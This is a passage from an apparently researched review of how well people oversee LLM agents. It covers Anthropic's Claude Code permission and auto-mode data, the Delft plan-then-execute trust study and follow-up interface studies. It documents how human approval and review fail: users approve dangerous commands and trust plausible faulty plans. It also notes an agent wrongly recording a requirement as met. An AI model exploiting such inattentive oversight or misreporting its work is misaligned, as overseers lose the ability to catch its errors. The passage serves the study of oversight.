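Figures from a commercial product are even less encouraging. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the actions it asks permission for but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Most of the actions are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself indicate carelessness, and users may reject a plan out of preference rather than because it contains an error.

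The company's experiment is stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to check each action and block risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands.

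Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these numbers to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not hurt them, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the drop over a session, because the stakes were the same at the start. The Delft experiment's six short tasks, with 19 actions in total, may have been too short to show how far people's attention falls. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

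## Whether users trusted the right plans and results

Having people review an agent's work helps only if they can tell good work from bad. He and colleagues measured this with two calibrated-trust scores, one for plans and one for results, each the share of judgements that were correct. The average score was about 0.50 for plans in all four groups and between 0.64 and 0.66 for results. Letting people step in did not raise either score.

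He, Demartini and Gadiraju warn in the abstract that users "can easily mistrust the LLM agents with plans that seem plausible". They use "mistrust" to mean misplaced trust rather than doubt, its usual meaning. Participants trusted the agent when they should have doubted it.

### Trust in the plans

| Task | Starting plan | Fully automatic | Execution-only | Planning-only | Both-stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
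| Currency | Faulty | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Credit card | Faulty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| TV repair | Faulty | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Alarm | Correct | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Flights | Correct | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Japan trip | Correct | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | | **0.51** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

The results did not support H1, the hypothesis that people who could edit the plan would be better at judging it. Being able to edit made a significant difference only on the alarm task, where the people who could not edit scored higher. This is probably because some people made a correct plan worse by editing it and then trusted their own version. In the planning-only group, at least 12 of 61 people made the alarm plan worse, and about 12 scored 0.

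He and colleagues did not report how many people trusted each plan, but this can be worked out from the scores for the two groups that could not edit the plans. In the fully automatic group, 89%, 79% and 90% trusted the faulty plans for the currency exchange, the card payment and the TV repair. For the correct plans (alarm, flights and Japan trip), the figures were 94%, 87% and 81%. On average, 86% trusted a faulty plan and 87% trusted a correct one. In the execution-only group, the averages were 89% for faulty plans and 87% for correct ones.

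Someone who said yes to all six starting plans would be right about three of them and score exactly 0.50. Saying no to all six would give the same score, as would tossing a coin, on average. The participants therefore did about as well as they would have by guessing.

The comparison is slightly different for the editing groups because their edits changed some plans. By the paper's count, 717 runs had a perfect plan, 381 of them in the groups that could not edit. That leaves 336 of the editing groups' 726 runs, so saying yes every time would have scored 0.46. People in these groups scored 0.50. They may have judged a little better, or just said no more often.

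The same arithmetic explains two correlations that seem to conflict. Plan quality correlated strongly with calibrated trust in the plan (0.72) but hardly at all with trust (0.06, not significant by the study's threshold). He and colleagues took the strong correlation to mean that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. But the correlation would still be about 0.70 if 87% of people said yes to every starting plan, because "yes" is the right answer only for a good plan. The 0.06 correlation is a better measure of whether people could tell good plans from bad ones.

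### Problems with the plan score

The researchers asked people whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, but scored the answers against the researchers' own rating of the plan. In two tasks, that rating did not match how often the runs succeeded. In the fully automatic group, 79% trusted the card payment plan and 78% of the runs succeeded, yet every "yes" counted as an error because the plan's rating was 3. For the Japan trip, 81% trusted the plan and every "yes" counted as right, although only 6% of the runs succeeded.

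The published figures allow a rough rescoring of the fully automatic group against what actually happened. This assumes that people's answers were unrelated to how their own run went, which is reasonable because they had no influence on it. The card payment score rises from 0.21 to about 0.66, and the Japan trip score falls from 0.81 to about 0.23. The average moves only from 0.51 to about 0.53, and saying yes every time would have scored 0.54. The flaw therefore greatly changes the scores for single tasks, but the overall finding still holds.

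"Yes" could also mean different things in different groups. In the execution-only group, 97% said yes to the TV repair plan, but some of them might have noticed its unnecessary step and trusted the plan anyway, knowing they could override the action later.

He et al. highlighted the poor calibration of trust in the high-risk tasks. But these were also the tasks with faulty plans, and just as many people might have wrongly trusted a faulty plan for a low-risk task. This overlap is less of a problem for the finding that people trusted faulty and correct plans equally, because high stakes and a faulty plan should both have made them warier.

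Users trusted a plan less when the task felt riskier (a correlation of −0.29). But perceived risk was only weakly related to the plan's actual quality (−0.14), so it was a poor indicator of a bad plan.

### Trust in the results

H3 was the hypothesis that checking each action would make people better at judging the result. For this test, the researchers again left out runs in which editing had made the plan worse. The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, shows the score someone would have gotten by trusting every result. This equals the share of correct results in the remaining runs.

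| Task | Fully automatic | Execution-only | Planning-only | Both-stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Credit card | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| TV repair | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Alarm | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Flights | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Japan trip | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| **Average** | **0.66** | **0.65** | **0.64** | **0.65** |
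| Saying yes every time | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

No difference between groups was significant, so H3 was not supported either. But people judged results better than plans. Their scores were 12 to 14 points higher than always answering yes would have earned in three of the groups, and 7 points higher in the both-stages group.

In the currency exchange task, nobody in the two groups with fixed plans got a correct result, so everyone who trusted the result was wrong. In the fully automatic group, 89% had trusted the plan but only 52% trusted the result, evidently because many people became suspicious when they saw the agent make one trade instead of two. About half still did not notice or did not mind that the sale was missing. In the execution-only group, where people had approved each action, 56% trusted the result.

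In the Japan trip task, around 60% of the fully automatic group trusted a wrong result. The mistake was harder to see because the agent had booked a complete trip, but along the wrong route.

### Confidence, workload and experience

Users who could edit plans were significantly less confident about the plan than the fully automatic group, and those who could check actions were significantly less confident about the execution. This lower confidence did not come with better judgement, as calibration scores did not improve. Being able to step in also did not significantly change users' answers to the trust questionnaire, where average ratings were between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5.

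Involving users in planning or execution also increased their workload, as follow-up tests confirmed. Involvement in planning significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and involvement in execution affected effort and how well people felt they had done.

People who described themselves as experienced with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging results (a correlation of −0.20), as were people generally inclined to trust technology (−0.17). Both groups also gave the agent higher trust ratings and saw less risk in the tasks. The correlations are weak, and people estimated their own experience. Neither trait was related to how well people judged plans, perhaps because hardly anyone could tell good plans from bad.

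### Why faulty plans looked right

He and colleagues suggested that people trusted the faulty plans because they looked plausible. All six were neatly numbered and logically ordered, and they covered most of what the user had asked for. As evidence, the researchers quoted one participant who wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement", and another who called the planning stage "helpful and trustworthy". They also cited a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024), in which convincing explanations led people to rely on a language model when it was wrong.

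This is weak support, because the experiment never varied how plausible a plan looked. A proper test would need some plausible-looking plans that fail and some implausible-looking ones that work. A simpler explanation for the currency plan is that people may have understood it but forgotten the agent's one-action rule.

Gaole He's doctoral thesis has somewhat better evidence from a different task, in which 306 people decided on loan applications. Those who could question the AI system in a conversation tended to rely on it more than those who saw its explanations on a dashboard, including when it was wrong. Having an LLM agent run the conversation made this over-reliance worse, and people understood less about how the system decided. The thesis concludes that designers should make explanations only as convincing as the system is trustworthy.

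Another experiment in the thesis casts doubt on the comparison with debugging that led to H1. People who practised debugging an AI system that detected fake reviews came to rely on it less overall, but did not get better at choosing when to rely on it.

Critical thinking can also make people trust an AI system too little. In a fact-checking experiment with 233 people, working through the system's reasoning step by step helped participants when its advice was misleading, but it also seems to have led some of them to reject good advice.

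Simply showing people the steps may raise trust. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, had 45 people use a voice assistant in a simulated car. One version announced its planned steps and intermediate results, while the other spoke only when it had finished. People trusted the version that announced its steps more (an effect size of 0.38, usually considered small to medium). It also felt faster and less demanding to them.

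The study, by a team that included several BMW researchers, measured how much people trusted the assistant, but not whether they trusted it at the right times. Higher trust may be a good result in itself for a carmaker, but for someone supervising payments it is good only if the assistant deserves that trust. Every group in the Delft Plan-Then-Execute experiment saw a plan, so there is no way to tell how much of their trust came from seeing one.

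Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a sensible-looking process misleads people. They ran three studies of 12 people each, and eight people took part in both of the first two. In the second study, people judged answers that a web-browsing agent had already produced. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

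People caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process, and 65% when they saw a checklist of what a correct answer required. The designs used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But the reasons people gave fit the plausibility explanation well, and the Delft experiment had little evidence about people's reasons.

### Finding mistakes in finished work

The interface that helped people find errors faster came from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. It built on the checklist and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with it and four with a basic version. They took an average of 230 seconds to find the errors they caught with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the basic version. Their accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the basic version, a difference of two correct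 judgements out of 48.

The published averages imply that this small gain of two correct judgements came from rejecting fewer good answers, and that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Their confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. The researchers suspected that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this rise, since the interface showed one even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

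In the Delft experiment, users who stepped in became less confident, but their judgement did not improve. In this study, a clearer interface raised users' confidence, again with little effect on their judgement. A user's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent's work is right.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a tool that turns the record of a finished task into a graph of its steps. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed work that contained a mistake. They judged the work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

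The graph helped most when the mistake changed the structure of the work. In one task, the user's instructions had mixed up which news articles should go to Slack and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six people noticed with the graph, and one of six without it. The graph helped less when the agent had accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European, which three of six people noticed with the graph and two of six without it. By analogy, a graph might have helped users notice the missing sale in the currency exchange, but would probably have helped less with the wrong route to Japan.

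People were also right more often when they compared sources, such as the original request and the output (17 of 23 sessions), than when they looked only at the final output (one of 10). One participant accepted a faulty result after counting three CVs and three rows in the spreadsheet and assuming that everything was fine.

Every piece of work in this study contained a mistake, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The graph may have made people better judges, or it may have made them more suspicious. Finding out which would require a study that also included correct work.

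### Trust carried over from earlier tasks

People's trust in an assistant also carries over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated assistant for three kinds of task. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each time, people chose whether to rely on the assistant or do the task themselves, then saw the correct answer.

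Users' estimates of the assistant's accuracy partly carried over to a new kind of task. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. How often people relied on the assistant depended more on these estimates than on their confidence in their own ability.

People also changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, would require. For example, if a user's initial belief is as strong as if they had seen seven successes in ten tries, and the assistant then fails, their estimate should fall from 70% to 64% (seven in eleven). A user who adjusts half as much would lower it only to about 67%.

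In the Delft experiment, someone who had just watched the agent book two flights correctly may have trusted it more with the currency exchange that followed. Random ordering spread such effects evenly across the groups but did not remove them. He et al. also do not mention telling participants whether each result was correct. Without that feedback, a user who did not notice the missing sale would have had no reason to trust the next plan less.
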